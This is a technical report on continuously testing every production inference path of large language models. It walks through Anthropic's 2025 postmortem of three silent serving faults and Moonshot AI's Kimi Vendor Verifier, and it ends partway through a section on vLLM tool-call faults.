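# Continuous end-to-end testing of every production inference path

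## How a request reaches a model, and why the served model can differ from the tested one

Continuous end-to-end testing of production inference paths means sending test requests to an AI model through every route its users' requests take, for as long as the model is offered, and checking that the replies are still as good as they should be. This testing is useful because a company may evaluate a large language model, such as Claude or DeepSeek, in one configuration of chips, software and settings, then serve it to the public in many. The replies can differ between configurations even when the weights, the billions of learned numbers that make up the model, are the same.

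An inference path is one complete route from a user's request to the model's reply, including the seller, region, router, software, chip, numeric format and settings used along the way. The serving stack is all the hardware and software used to produce replies from the model's stored weights.

Several companies may be involved in a single path. The model maker trains the model, the host runs it and answers requests, and the seller is the company whose service the customer buys. Anthropic makes Claude, but the host and seller vary. Amazon's cloud sells Claude in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, Anthropic operates the stack behind the first, and Amazon operates the stack behind the other, Amazon Bedrock. Google runs the Claude models that Google Cloud sells, while Anthropic runs those in Microsoft's Foundry on Microsoft's machines.

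The maker of an open-weight model may have no dealings with the companies that host it, because anyone can download and run the model. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, found that 23 of the 29 hosts listed by one Chinese measurement service in late 2025 offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. They argue that a model's name does not determine what a customer gets, because context limits, speed and error handling vary by host and from month to month.

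Engineers often call any host a "provider". In the EU's AI Act, the word means whoever develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A host is therefore not automatically a provider. From here on, this report uses "provider" only in the legal sense.

### Tokens, sampling and number formats

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that may be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. From the tokens so far it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, the probability of that token coming next is

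*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where *T* is the temperature. Suppose that two tokens score 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1 the first is about 2.7 times as likely as the second; at 0.5 it is about 7.4 times as likely. A program called the sampler draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and the calculation starts again for the next. At temperature 0 the sampler simply takes the token with the highest score, a procedure called greedy decoding. On paper, greedy decoding always gives the same reply to the same prompt.

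The FP32 format uses 32 bits for each of a model's numbers. FP16 and BF16 use 16, and BF16 keeps fewer digits than FP16 but covers a wider range. Quantization means storing or computing these numbers with fewer bits, often 8 or 4, to save cost. A host that stores the weights this way is running a rounded copy of them, usually under the same model name. OpenRouter passes requests on to many hosts, and its *Provider Routing* documentation warns that quantized models may do worse on some prompts. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that put the accuracy loss at 2 to 8 percentage points for 8-bit and 4-bit versions.

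### The route, step by step

When a customer types a question into a shop's help assistant, the application wraps the question in a harness, which is the product software around the model. The harness includes default settings, memory, tool handling and a system prompt, which contains standing instructions. The system prompt alone can change how well a model appears to perform. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper about the French government's public site for comparing chatbots, reports that a model called Chocolatine needed its own system prompt to perform comparably with the other models.

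The request then goes to a seller's interface, and sellers do not all offer the same functions. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* lists the web search that Anthropic runs on its own servers as unsupported, so a question about this morning's news may get a different answer through that interface. Context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once, also varies, so a long contract that fits on one path may lose its last pages on another.

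Some customers go through a router, a service that forwards each request to one of several hosts. OpenRouter makes a weighted random choice among them, gives less traffic to hosts that return many errors, and keeps a conversation with one host while that host still has the earlier turns in its cache. Hosts may use different numeric formats, and *compar:IA* notes that some may serve versions of 8 bits or fewer without saying so. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026) used OpenRouter to label sentences from British party manifestos 100 times each, at temperature 0, with eight models and 33 hosts. Depending on the model, 26% to 92% of the sentences got the same label every time. For five of the eight models, most of the variation arose within single hosts rather than from switching between hosts. On their own hardware,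 the labels never changed.

The request then goes to a region, the group of data centres that processes it. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* says that global endpoints send a request wherever there is capacity, while regional endpoints keep it in one place, and promises the same performance from both. A request sent to a different region can still run on a different chip or an older software release. The choice of endpoint may also limit the choice of model, since Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* restricts regional endpoints to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and earlier.

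Inside the host's system, a chat template turns the conversation into one long string, with markers for where each turn begins. A single stray marker can make the model less accurate. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared five serving programs and a reference program, running the same models on the same chip. One of the five, Ollama, added an extra start-of-text token to already formatted prompts. Removing it raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 8.34 points.

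The string then reaches a chip, and the same model may run on several kinds. Anthropic serves Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and each needs its own optimizations, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*. In 2025, Anthropic traced weeks of poor Claude replies to three faults in its infrastructure. Even two GPUs from one manufacturer can produce different results. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a small reasoning model in BF16 with greedy decoding under twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. Its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics contest varied with a standard deviation of about 9 points, or about three of the contest's 30 problems. On a 500-problem set, the same model's accuracy varied by about 1 point.

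A compiler translates the model's mathematics into instructions for the chip, and small programs called kernels carry out operations such as multiplying matrices. This software also settles details that people rarely think of as part of the model, such as which token to choose when two have exactly equal scores. The standard PyTorch library takes the one with the lower number in the vocabulary, while LMDeploy, a serving program, took whichever one its parallel threads happened to return. After Pape and colleagues patched LMDeploy to follow PyTorch, one model's score on GPQA, a set of 198 hard science questions, fell by 3.54 percentage points, or seven questions.

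The sampler has its own defaults. For one small Llama model, Masoudian and colleagues found a default temperature of 0.6 in Hugging Face's library, 0.8 in Ollama and 1.0 in vLLM, another widely used serving program. By default, vLLM also cuts replies off after 16 tokens, while Ollama sets no limit. Ollama also applies a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. This is a problem in mathematics, where working has to repeat numbers. Pape and colleagues found that switching the penalty off raised one reasoning model's GSM8K score by 11.67 points.

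Hosts cache their calculations for text they have already processed, such as a system prompt that thousands of requests share, so they don't have to repeat them. Starting from the cache splits the remaining arithmetic differently than processing the whole text from the beginning. Turning caching off raised a model's GPQA score by 3.54 points in Ollama and lowered it by 0.51 points, or one question, in another program.

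Finally, the reply travels back, usually in small pieces as the sampler produces them. If the model calls two tools at once, such as an order lookup and a refund, the pieces of both calls arrive mixed together. *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes how a gateway that mislabels the pieces can merge the two into one malformed call, even though the model generated both correctly.

Ordinary settings cause much of the difference between the tested model and the served one. The widest gap that Pape and colleagues measured between serving programs was 16.6 points, and they traced much of it to the extra token and the repetition penalty, which anyone who knows about them can correct. The purely numerical effects were mostly smaller and did not consistently raise or lower scores. Their models had 4 to 30 billion parameters, and each handled one request at a time on one chip. It is not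 known how similar the sizes of these effects would be in a large commercial service.

### Why identical hardware gives different replies

Numerical effects begin with rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Yuan and colleagues give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in BF16. The next number BF16 can represent after 1 is 1.0078 (to four decimals). Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1.0 then gives 1.0043, which is more than halfway to 1.0078 and rounds up to it. Adding the small numbers to 1.0 one at a time gives 1, because each sum is less than halfway and rounds back down.

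Suppose that sum is the score of token A, and the score of an invented alternative, token B, is the sum of 0.0016, 1.0 and 0.0026, added in that order. In exact arithmetic, A scores 1.0043 and B scores 1.0042.

| Order of addition | Score of A | Score of B | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second, then third | 1.0078 | 1 | A |
| First and third, then second | 1 | 1.0078 | B |

Yuan and colleagues recorded such a reversal in a real model. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Under another configuration, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the two replies diverged from that point.

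Even on the same machine, the order of additions can change, mostly because of other people's requests. A host processes requests in batches because chips work more efficiently that way. The batch size alters the shape of the matrices, and the kernels split their sums to suit that shape. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines that identifies the main cause as varying server load, which changes the batch size, and adds that CPUs and TPUs have the same problem. Many engineers used to blame parallel threads that finish in an unpredictable order.

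Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) separate the two explanations in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* They ran a small model twice on the same texts, one text at a time, and none of the 32,640 token choices changed. When they ran the texts in batches of 32, about 0.2% of the choices changed (62 in total), and in every case the two highest scores were within 0.05 of each other. The effect can also disappear by accident. In a further test with BF16, texts of 512 tokens showed no disturbance at any batch size they tried, but at 256 tokens more than half of the score gaps shifted slightly.

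Hosts can prevent this variation by accepting slower inference. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode for the serving program SGLang that keeps the order of the sums the same for every batch. In one test of 50 trials, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs and the fixed mode produced one. The fixed mode ran about 34% slower on average, and LMSYS recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

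But a different reply is not necessarily a worse one. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared BF16 with FP16 on identical hardware and found that 49% to 100% of greedy replies differed, depending on the model and the task. When one model wrote short programs, only 26.2% were identical in both formats, yet 97.6% had the same result when run, pass or fail. But on school mathematics, changing the format changed whether the same model's final answer was correct for 19% of the problems.

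### Silent failures and the number of paths

Harmless variation of this sort can hide real damage. In a silent failure, the system passes every technical check but gives worse or wrong answers. Ordinary monitoring checks whether a server responds, how quickly, and how often it returns an error. A fluent wrong answer takes about as long to produce as a right one and returns the same HTTP status code, 200, which signals success. With Ollama's extra start token, for example, every request succeeded, but the model was eight points worse at arithmetic. Pandey and Singh call this kind of monitoring structurally blind to such faults. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, add that even when somebody notices a change in behaviour, records of delays and error rates do not reveal which component caused it. A single user would also struggle to identify a fault,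 because a sound model also makes mistakes and varies its wording from day to day.

Detecting a silent failure therefore requires checking the answers from the affected path, and there may be many paths. Suppose a company serves one model on 3 types of chip, in 4 regions, through 3 sellers, with 2 context lengths and 2 numeric formats. That gives up to 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 144 paths. The real number is lower, because a seller may use only one type of chip and a region may not have every type. But this count leaves out software versions, and an update may break a path that worked last week.

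People disagree about who should do the checking. Some want the companies that serve a model to test every live path themselves, while others want model makers to check each host of their models, or outsiders to audit what users actually receive. Sceptics expect more from releasing changes gradually and listening to complaints. People also disagree about how often a path needs testing and whether the law should require it.

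## The view that companies should test every live path themselves

A company that serves a model can send test requests down any of its own paths at any time, see which server answered, look up what its engineers recently changed, and undo the change. No outsider can do all of this, which is the main argument for making these companies responsible for continuous testing. Anthropic publicly committed to such testing in September 2025, after three faults made Claude's replies worse for weeks without showing up in the company's evaluations.

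### Three overlapping faults in Claude

In April 2024, some users complained that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied, in a comment Willison reposted, that tens of thousands of identical servers loaded the same unchanging model file and ran the same software. "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen," he wrote. By the summer of 2025, Claude ran on three families of chips, and using the same model file no longer guaranteed that its replies would stay the same.

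New complaints about Claude began in early August 2025. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the faults behind them overlapped, which made each one harder to diagnose. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that by late August, developers were sharing bad replies on Reddit, X and YouTube and speculating that Anthropic was throttling Claude or had secretly swapped the model. Anthropic denied ever lowering quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

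The first fault sent requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic was preparing to offer Sonnet 4 with a context window of a million tokens and had configured separate servers for it. From 5 August, some ordinary short requests went to those servers and got worse replies. The postmortem does not explain why the long-context servers handled short requests badly. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, the spreading of requests across servers, and the share rose, reaching 16% in the worst hour on 31 August.

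The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages usually went there too. One programmer could therefore get degraded responses for hours while a colleague noticed nothing. Anthropic estimates that about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, its programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

The misrouting was much rarer on other companies' platforms. On Amazon Bedrock it began on 12 August and peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. On Vertex AI, Google Cloud's AI service, it affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests between 27 August and 16 September. Someone who sent 1,000 test requests through Vertex AI in those weeks would have had less than a half-percent chance of seeing the fault even once, while the same requests sent to Anthropic's own interface in the worst hour would have triggered it about 160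 times. A clean result on one path is therefore weak evidence about another, even when both lead to the same model. Anthropic deployed the fix on 4 September, but the rollout took until 16 September on its own platform and Vertex AI, and until 18 September on Bedrock.

The second fault corrupted the models' text. On 25 August, Anthropic put a faulty configuration on its TPU servers, and an optimization meant to save time began to give high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, or an obvious syntax error in code. *Outage in Anthropic* (IsDown, 2025) preserves a status notice from 29 August that lists lower intelligence, malformed responses and trouble with tool calls in Opus 4.1, and attributes them to a rollout of the inference stack. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until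 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. It did not affect Bedrock or Vertex AI.

### The compiler fault and the workaround that hid it

The third fault was in the compiler for Google's TPUs, and it affected how Claude chooses its next token. Claude uses top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, usually 0.99 or 0.999, and ignores the rest. Finding those tokens is awkward because Claude is too big for one chip, so the scores are spread across dozens of them. An operation called approximate top-k speeds up the search. It may miss a few tokens near the bottom of the ranking, which rarely matters, but the compiler fault sometimes made it drop the most probable token.

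Suppose, for example, that after "The capital of France is", the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.97, "the" 0.02 and "Lyon" 0.01. If the search loses "Paris", the sampler can choose only between the other two. Their probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, which gives the model a one-in-three chance of writing "Lyon", even though it originally gave "Paris" a probability of 0.97.

Anthropic had seen a similar symptom before. In December 2024 its engineers noticed that the TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature 0. They traced this to mismatched number formats. The model computed probabilities in BF16, but the compiler converted some operations to FP32, the chip's native format, to save time, so two steps that needed to identify the same top token could fail to do so. As a simplified example, BF16 cannot hold 0.97 exactly and stores 0.96875. If one step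 records the highest probability as 0.97 and another searches the BF16 values for a token with at least that probability, it finds none. The engineers added a workaround.

In August 2025 they rewrote the sampling code to fix the mismatch properly and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding the separate fault in approximate top-k. The new code went live on 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both dates). It degraded responses from Haiku 3.5, and probably some from Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

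This fault was very hard to diagnose because it occurred only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. It also depended on which operations ran before or after it and on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next, and the code that triggered the fault on TPUs gave correct results on CPUs. Anthropic could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but undid the change there anyway. It then replaced approximate top-k with an exact version and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

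### Why Anthropic's checks missed the faults

Anthropic was already testing Claude, but its tests did not expose the faults. The company says it used benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, along with spot checks by engineers and canary releases, in which a change goes to a small group first while engineers watch for trouble.

One reason is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A coding agent that writes a broken line usually sees the error message and fixes it, so a benchmark that scores only the finished program records a pass. The user has to wait through the extra attempts and thinks less of the session. The company also concedes that it relied too much on noisy evaluations, whose scores vary even when nothing is wrong.

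Canary releases have a different weakness because they check for problems soon after a change and among the few users who have received it. The routing fault affected fewer than 1% of requests for more than three weeks, then grew because of a second, unrelated change that seemed routine. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the new load balancing. It had no clear way to match user reports to recent changes, and the reports conflicted because each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on each platform.

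A fault that stops the service is far easier to deal with than a silent one. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2025) describes another routing mistake, that December, which caused the network to drop requests. Engineers restored service in 78 minutes, whereas the silent misrouting in August lasted 30 days before the first fix.

Privacy also slowed the investigation. Anthropic's internal controls restrict how and when engineers may look at users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback. Willison singled this out as a difficulty, since the rules that protect someone's medical questions from strangers also prevent an engineer from seeing the reply that would reveal the fault. Anthropic promised tools for investigating reports without weakening privacy, and encouraged people to send it examples through a command in Claude Code or the thumbs-down button in its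 apps. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's official incident notice, thanks the community for detailed reports that helped to isolate the bugs.

### Anthropic's promises and the evidence since

Anthropic promised to use more sensitive evaluations, which distinguish working implementations from broken ones more reliably, and to run quality evaluations continuously on its actual production systems. The second change is a response to the routing fault. An evaluation sent straight to a correctly configured server bypasses the load balancer, so it can't show whether the load balancer is sending users' requests to the wrong servers.

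The promises of more sensitive tests and continuous testing in production depend on each other. Anthropic's existing evaluations missed the damage, so running them all day on production servers might only have produced more reassuring scores. A more sensitive test run only in the laboratory would have missed any faults that occurred only in production.

Evidence of what Anthropic has done since comes mostly from its job advertisements. An advertisement that was online in August 2025, before the postmortem, already described real-time monitoring of model quality as one of the company's greatest challenges. Anthropic's *Performance Engineer, Inference Systems* (2026) describes a team responsible for checking that Claude's outputs are correct across hardware platforms, numeric formats and serving configurations. One sample project is to redesign the evaluation a release must pass, by working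 out which signals indicate real regressions and which are noise. The company was still advertising this project in August 2026, almost a year after the faults.

A second team looks after Claude on other companies' clouds. Anthropic's job advertisement *Staff + Sr. Software Engineer, Cloud Inference Launch Engineering* asks for shadow traffic, performance baselines and correctness checks that catch regressions before they reach production. It also asks for someone to find the causes of differences in Claude's behavior from one cloud to another. Job advertisements show what a company is hiring people to do, which is weaker evidence than a published result. These advertisements are also more explicit about testing before release than about the continuous tests on live systems that Anthropic had promised.

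One sign suggests that live monitoring has improved. In 2025, Anthropic took weeks to determine whether its inference layer was causing users' complaints. When users again complained about Claude Code in spring 2026, the cause was in the product software. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says the company could "immediately confirm" that its inference layer was unaffected, but does not explain how.

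Engineers at two rival companies sympathized. InfoQ quotes Clive Chan of OpenAI calling machine-learning infrastructure "really hard", and Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind asking whether the flexibility of three hardware platforms is worth the loss in development speed and customer experience for Anthropic. Schmid's question suggests another remedy, which is to have fewer paths to test. Anthropic has so many because it needs their computing capacity and geographic spread to serve users around the world.

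### Canary prompts

A canary prompt is a fixed test request, with a known expected answer, that a company sends to a live path at intervals. Because the company wrote the prompt, its engineers can read the whole exchange without seeing anyone's private conversation.

The choice of prompts matters more than their number. A good prompt has an answer that a program can check and that the healthy model gets right nearly every time, so a failure suggests a fault. Very easy questions make poor canaries because a slightly damaged model still answers them correctly. A long calculation or a strict output format is better because one bad token can spoil the result. The set should also exercise every feature that customers use on that path, including tool calls, long documents and cached system prompts. A 2025 Google Cloud outage, unrelated to language models, shows why. According to the explanation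 Willison quotes, Google had rolled out new code region by region, but the part that later failed never ran during the rollout because only a certain policy change could trigger it.

A canary request has to enter through the same public interface as a customer's, and nothing in it should allow the router to recognize it as a test. Each canary should normally open a new conversation, because with sticky routing a continued conversation would return to the same server every time and could miss a fault on another. If the prompt's wording never changes, the host may reuse its earlier calculations, and the test will cover only the cached path. Putting a random number at the start of some prompts forces a fresh calculation.

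Keeping the prompts secret makes the test more reliable. Engineers who know the prompts may, even with good intentions, tune the system until those particular prompts pass. If the prompts leak onto the web, a later model may learn the answers in training and repeat them even when its reasoning has gotten worse. A company can publish its method and the kinds of questions it asks, while sharing the exact wording with only a small group and regularly replacing some of the prompts.

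How often a company should run the tests depends on how soon it wants to know about a fault and how rare a fault it hopes to find. The tests should run during both busy and quiet hours, because batch sizes change with traffic and the top-k fault appeared only at some batch sizes.

Tests can score more than whether an answer is right. A program can search an English reply for Thai or Chinese characters, and Anthropic added a test of this kind to its deployment process after the faults. It can also record log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives each token, which may shift before any wrong word appears. But these would not necessarily reveal a fault like the one in top-k, where the model's probabilities were sound and the mistake came afterwards, when a token was chosen. A direct check is to run the prompt at temperature 0 and confirm that every token chosen was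 the most probable one.

Canary prompts work best against the corruption fault, because a program could easily recognize its symptoms. They also work against the routing fault if the company records which group of servers answered each prompt. It can then flag any short request that reached a long-context server, whatever the reply looks like. Only the host can see this. The company would need more than a handful of canaries, because at a rate of 0.8%, a hundred of them would include, on average, less than one misrouted request. Canaries are weakest against the top-k fault, because the same prompt could run many times in a row without triggering it.

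### Shadow evaluations

In a shadow evaluation, the company sends copies of real or realistic requests through a second path and compares its replies with those from the live path. Users don't see the second path's replies. The second path may run a new release that isn't live yet, or a reference model, which is a trusted copy of the model in a known configuration. Comparing against a reference model tests the live path. Shadow requests are far more varied than any list of canaries, so they can expose faults that nobody thought to write a test for.

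Comparing the replies is the difficult part, because two sound replies often differ in wording and a word-for-word comparison would raise constant false alarms. It is more useful to compare outcomes, such as whether two programs pass the same tests or two replies call the same tool. The company also needs to know how often the reference model's own replies differ in outcome when it answers the same requests twice, since only a higher rate than that suggests a fault.

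For open-ended replies, the company can ask another model to judge which is better. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) lists the known biases of such judges, including a preference for longer replies, confident replies, and replies in a certain position. An easy remedy for position bias is to run each comparison in both orders and count a tie if the verdict changes. Judges also favour output from their own model family, but this matters less here because both replies come from the same model.

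Where the copying happens determines what the test can find. The routing fault affected requests on their way to the servers. A copy taken after the load balancer has chosen a server, and replayed on the correct one, would show that the reply was worse. A copy that goes straight from one test server to another would show nothing. To test for the top-k fault, the company would have to run the copies on the same kind of chip and in batches as large as customers' requests form, because a nearly idle shadow server might never produce the batch sizes that caused it. Given realistic batches, this is the instrument I would expect—

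with some caution, given how erratically that fault behaved—to find it soonest.

Shadow evaluations raise the privacy conflict again, because copying a customer's request means processing that person's words a second time, for a purpose they may not expect, and possibly storing two replies. A company can limit itself to requests from its own staff and from customers who have agreed, or write artificial requests that resemble real ones. It can also have a program compare the replies, keep the scores and delete the text, though engineers then learn that something is wrong without seeing an example. The shadow copy also needs simulated tools, so that if the original request leads Claude to issue a refund, the copy doesn't issue a second one.

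### Regression suites

A regression suite is a fixed set of tests that a company reruns after each change, or on a schedule, to check whether quality has dropped. Commey recommends 50 to 200 cases, few enough to run on every change. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, group the cases by the kind of damage a failure would do and give each group its own threshold. With a single average, small gains in some groups could hide a large drop in another. In their example of a coding assistant, more than 95% of the database code must pass its tests, every piece of structured output must have the right format, and no code may contain a security violation.

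Both works address companies that build products on somebody else's model, but a host can use the same method. Chishti and colleagues tried the method by hand on several Claude models, with 25 prompts and three to five runs of each. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. Chishti and colleagues suspected an unannounced change in infrastructure, but with so few runs, chance could also explain the difference.

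Companies should run the suite for routine changes as well as major ones. The load-balancing change of 29 August was routine, and a company that tests only new models and major releases would have deployed it untested. New compilers, sampling code and system prompts should also trigger the suite. When Commey added generic rules to the user prompt of a small Qwen model, its score on questions about supplied documents fell from 26 out of 30 to 9.

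Each path needs its own baseline, a set of scores to compare later runs with. The company should keep the scores from launch as well as those from the latest release. If it tolerates a loss of half a point and compares each release only with the one before, scores can fall 2.5 points over five releases without breaking the rule.

A company should also decide in advance what result will cause it to undo a change, because people under pressure to ship find reasons to delay. Commey suggests releasing a change to 5–10% of traffic, watching it for 24 to 48 hours, and rolling it back immediately if pass rates or user satisfaction fall. Anthropic's decision to roll back Sonnet 4 without having reproduced the fault follows the same principle of undoing a doubtful change before explaining what went wrong.

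Regression suites are well suited to the top-k fault because Anthropic had seen its symptom before. A test written in December 2024 to confirm that the most probable token always survives, and rerun on TPUs at many batch sizes when the engineers removed the workaround, would have targeted this fault. In a related criticism quoted by InfoQ, the programmer Mike Hearn was struck by the apparent absence of unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time, and thought Anthropic was simply relying more on evaluations. His criticism is partly fair, but this fault changed with the operations around it, so a unit test could have passed while the complete path failed. Regression suites are poorly suited to the routing fault unless they run through the public interface, and they would find the corruption only if they checked for stray characters or broken code.

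### A test schedule for one path

Suppose a company sells a model through its own interface and serves European customers from TPUs, in BF16, with the standard context window. The schedule below is an invented example for that single path, except for the gradual release figures, which are Commey's.

| When | Test | Condition for passing | Response to a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 5 minutes | Two canary prompts, each in a new conversation | Correct answer, no stray characters, reply from a standard-context server | Wrong server: alert an engineer. Wrong answer: send the prompt 20 more times |
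| Every hour | A four-turn conversation with a tool call and a cached system prompt | Correct tool call, usual number of cached tokens | Alert an engineer after two failures in a row |
| Daily, at the busiest and the quietest hour | A 200-case regression suite, run three times | Every category within its normal range of the launch score | Repeat the suite; stop new releases if it fails again |
| Before any change | The same suite, plus 2,000 shadow requests | No more disagreement with the reference model than it has with itself | Block the change |
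| After any change | Release to 5–10% of traffic for 24–48 hours, with canaries every minute | Same conditions as the regular canaries | Roll back automatically |

On a day without changes, this comes to 576 canary prompts, 96 conversation turns and 1,200 suite cases. At the routing fault's initial rate of 0.8%, about five of the day's canaries would have gone to the wrong servers, and the company could have seen this in the server records even if all five answers were correct. At Bedrock's peak rate, about one canary a day would have been misrouted. At the Vertex AI rate, the company would have waited more than a year for the first misrouted canary, but the fault would also have affected hardly any customers.

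The tests run on the same scarce chips that serve customers. Anthropic's *Software Engineer, Inference Deployment* (2026) acknowledges that validation and deployment compete with live requests for hardware, and treats scheduling both as the core of the job. A company with dozens of paths will probably run the full schedule of tests on the busiest ones and fewer tests on the rest, although a fault may go longest without a complaint on a rarely used path.

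The company's own tests also can't reach some parts of a path. In July 2026, two versions of LiteLLM, a program that customers run to pass requests to various models, disrupted caching for Claude Code sessions that went through one of Bedrock's interfaces. Wang, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) report that the replies stayed correct and every request returned a success code. But the share of requests that could reuse cached work fell from about 90% to between 25% and 45%, and the affected teams' daily spending doubled or tripled. The hourly test in the schedule counts cached tokens to catch this sort of fault, but it would have caught this one only if the company had sent the test through the customer's copy of LiteLLM.

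## The view that model makers should check every host of their models

When other companies host an open-weight model, its maker may be unable to see their records or make them fix a fault. Users still tend to blame the model when replies are poor. The blogger smitchaudhary argues that this makes open models look worse than closed ones, whose makers control far more of what users see.

The confusion can also affect research. People with private test questions often avoid a Chinese maker's own service and use hosts that promise not to keep data. *How far behind are open models* notes that faults at those hosts may exaggerate the gap between open and closed models.

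### Moonshot AI's case

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, thinks the maker should check the hosts. In 2025 it released the K2 Vendor Verifier, an open-source test of how well hosts served its Kimi K2 model. *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) explains that performance varied between hosts and customers had no easy way to check it. Moonshot AI wanted customers to choose hosts on performance as well as price and speed.

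Moonshot then released K2 Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers, and users began reporting odd benchmark scores. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many of these users had chosen the wrong sampling settings. The company fixed the temperature at 1.0 and top-p at 0.95 for thinking mode on its own interface, but this change didn't affect people who used other hosts. Later it noticed a stark difference on one benchmark between its official service and a third party's. It tested more hosts and concluded that such differences were widespread.

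In April 2026, Moonshot AI released a broader suite, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, alongside Kimi K2.6. Moonshot argues that a maker loses control over quality as more companies host its model. If users can't tell a weak model from a host's engineering mistake, it expects them to lose trust in open models altogether. It therefore promised to publish a leaderboard of hosts and to give hosts early access to new models, so they could test their systems before customers arrived. It also works with the developers of vLLM and other serving programs to fix faults at their source.

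### How the tool-call test works

The oldest part of the suite tests tool calls, such as a request for a web search. The test replays fixed conversations to a host, each with a list of available tools, and records whether the model calls a tool or answers in words. *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a version of the test for the general evaluation program EvalScope, uses the 2,000 conversations that Moonshot has published for K2 Thinking, which are half of the full set. They average about 4,300 characters, and the longest has more than 36,000.

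The program compares each decision with the one Moonshot's official service made in the same conversation. Precision is the share of the host's tool calls that came where the official service also called a tool. Recall is the share of the official service's calls that the host matched. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The invented counts below are for 1,000 conversations.

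| | Official service called a tool | Official service did not |
|---|---|---|
| Host called a tool | 240 | 80 |
| Host did not | 60 | 620 |

The host's precision is 240/320, or 0.75, and its recall is 240/300, or 0.80. Its F1 score is 2 × 0.75 × 0.80 / 1.55, or about 0.77. The agreement rate would be a misleading score. The two services agreed in 860 of the 1,000 conversations, but a broken host that never called a tool would still agree with the official service in 700 of them, and its F1 score would be 0.

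Moonshot's rough pass mark is 0.73. A perfect score is unrealistic because sampling can change a borderline decision. On one set of 4,000 conversations, Moonshot's own standard service called tools 1,286 times and its own "Turbo" service called them 1,301 times.

A second measure, schema accuracy, is the share of tool calls whose contents match the format the tool requires. For example, a call fails if it sends a single line of text to a search tool that expects a list of queries. Neither measure covers the quality of the query, so a host could call the search tool at the right moment and in the correct format but search for something useless.

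### The later tests

The 2026 suite has six parts, which Moonshot AI chose to expose different faults in a serving stack.

| Test | Faults it targets | Official service's score |
|---|---|---|
| Settings check | Failure to enforce limits on temperature, top-p and similar settings | A host must pass before the other tests begin |
| OCRBench, reading text in images | A broken image pipeline | 91.0 |
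| MMMU Pro Vision, questions about varied images | Errors in preparing images for the model | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025, contest mathematics, averaged over 32 runs | Cache faults and damage from quantization | 98.4 |
| Tool-call test | Calls at the wrong time or in the wrong format | Serves as the standard |
| SWE-Bench, a full coding task | Failures in long agent work | None given |

The image-reading test takes five minutes and gives a first warning. The mathematics test allows replies of up to 98,304 tokens, because some faults appear only in long replies. Moonshot has not released its coding test, which depends on a separate sandbox, so outsiders can't repeat the whole suite.

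Moonshot ran the full suite in about 15 hours on two servers with eight NVIDIA H20 chips each, or about 240 chip-hours. A host could reasonably run the suite before launching a model, but could not repeat it every hour.

### Three faults in serving Kimi K2

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes what happened when an engineer ran the original K2 test on vLLM. Moonshot's official service had made nearly 1,300 tool calls, all of them valid. The vLLM version made 248, of which 218 were valid. In most of the other conversations the model simply produced text, and the request finished normally.

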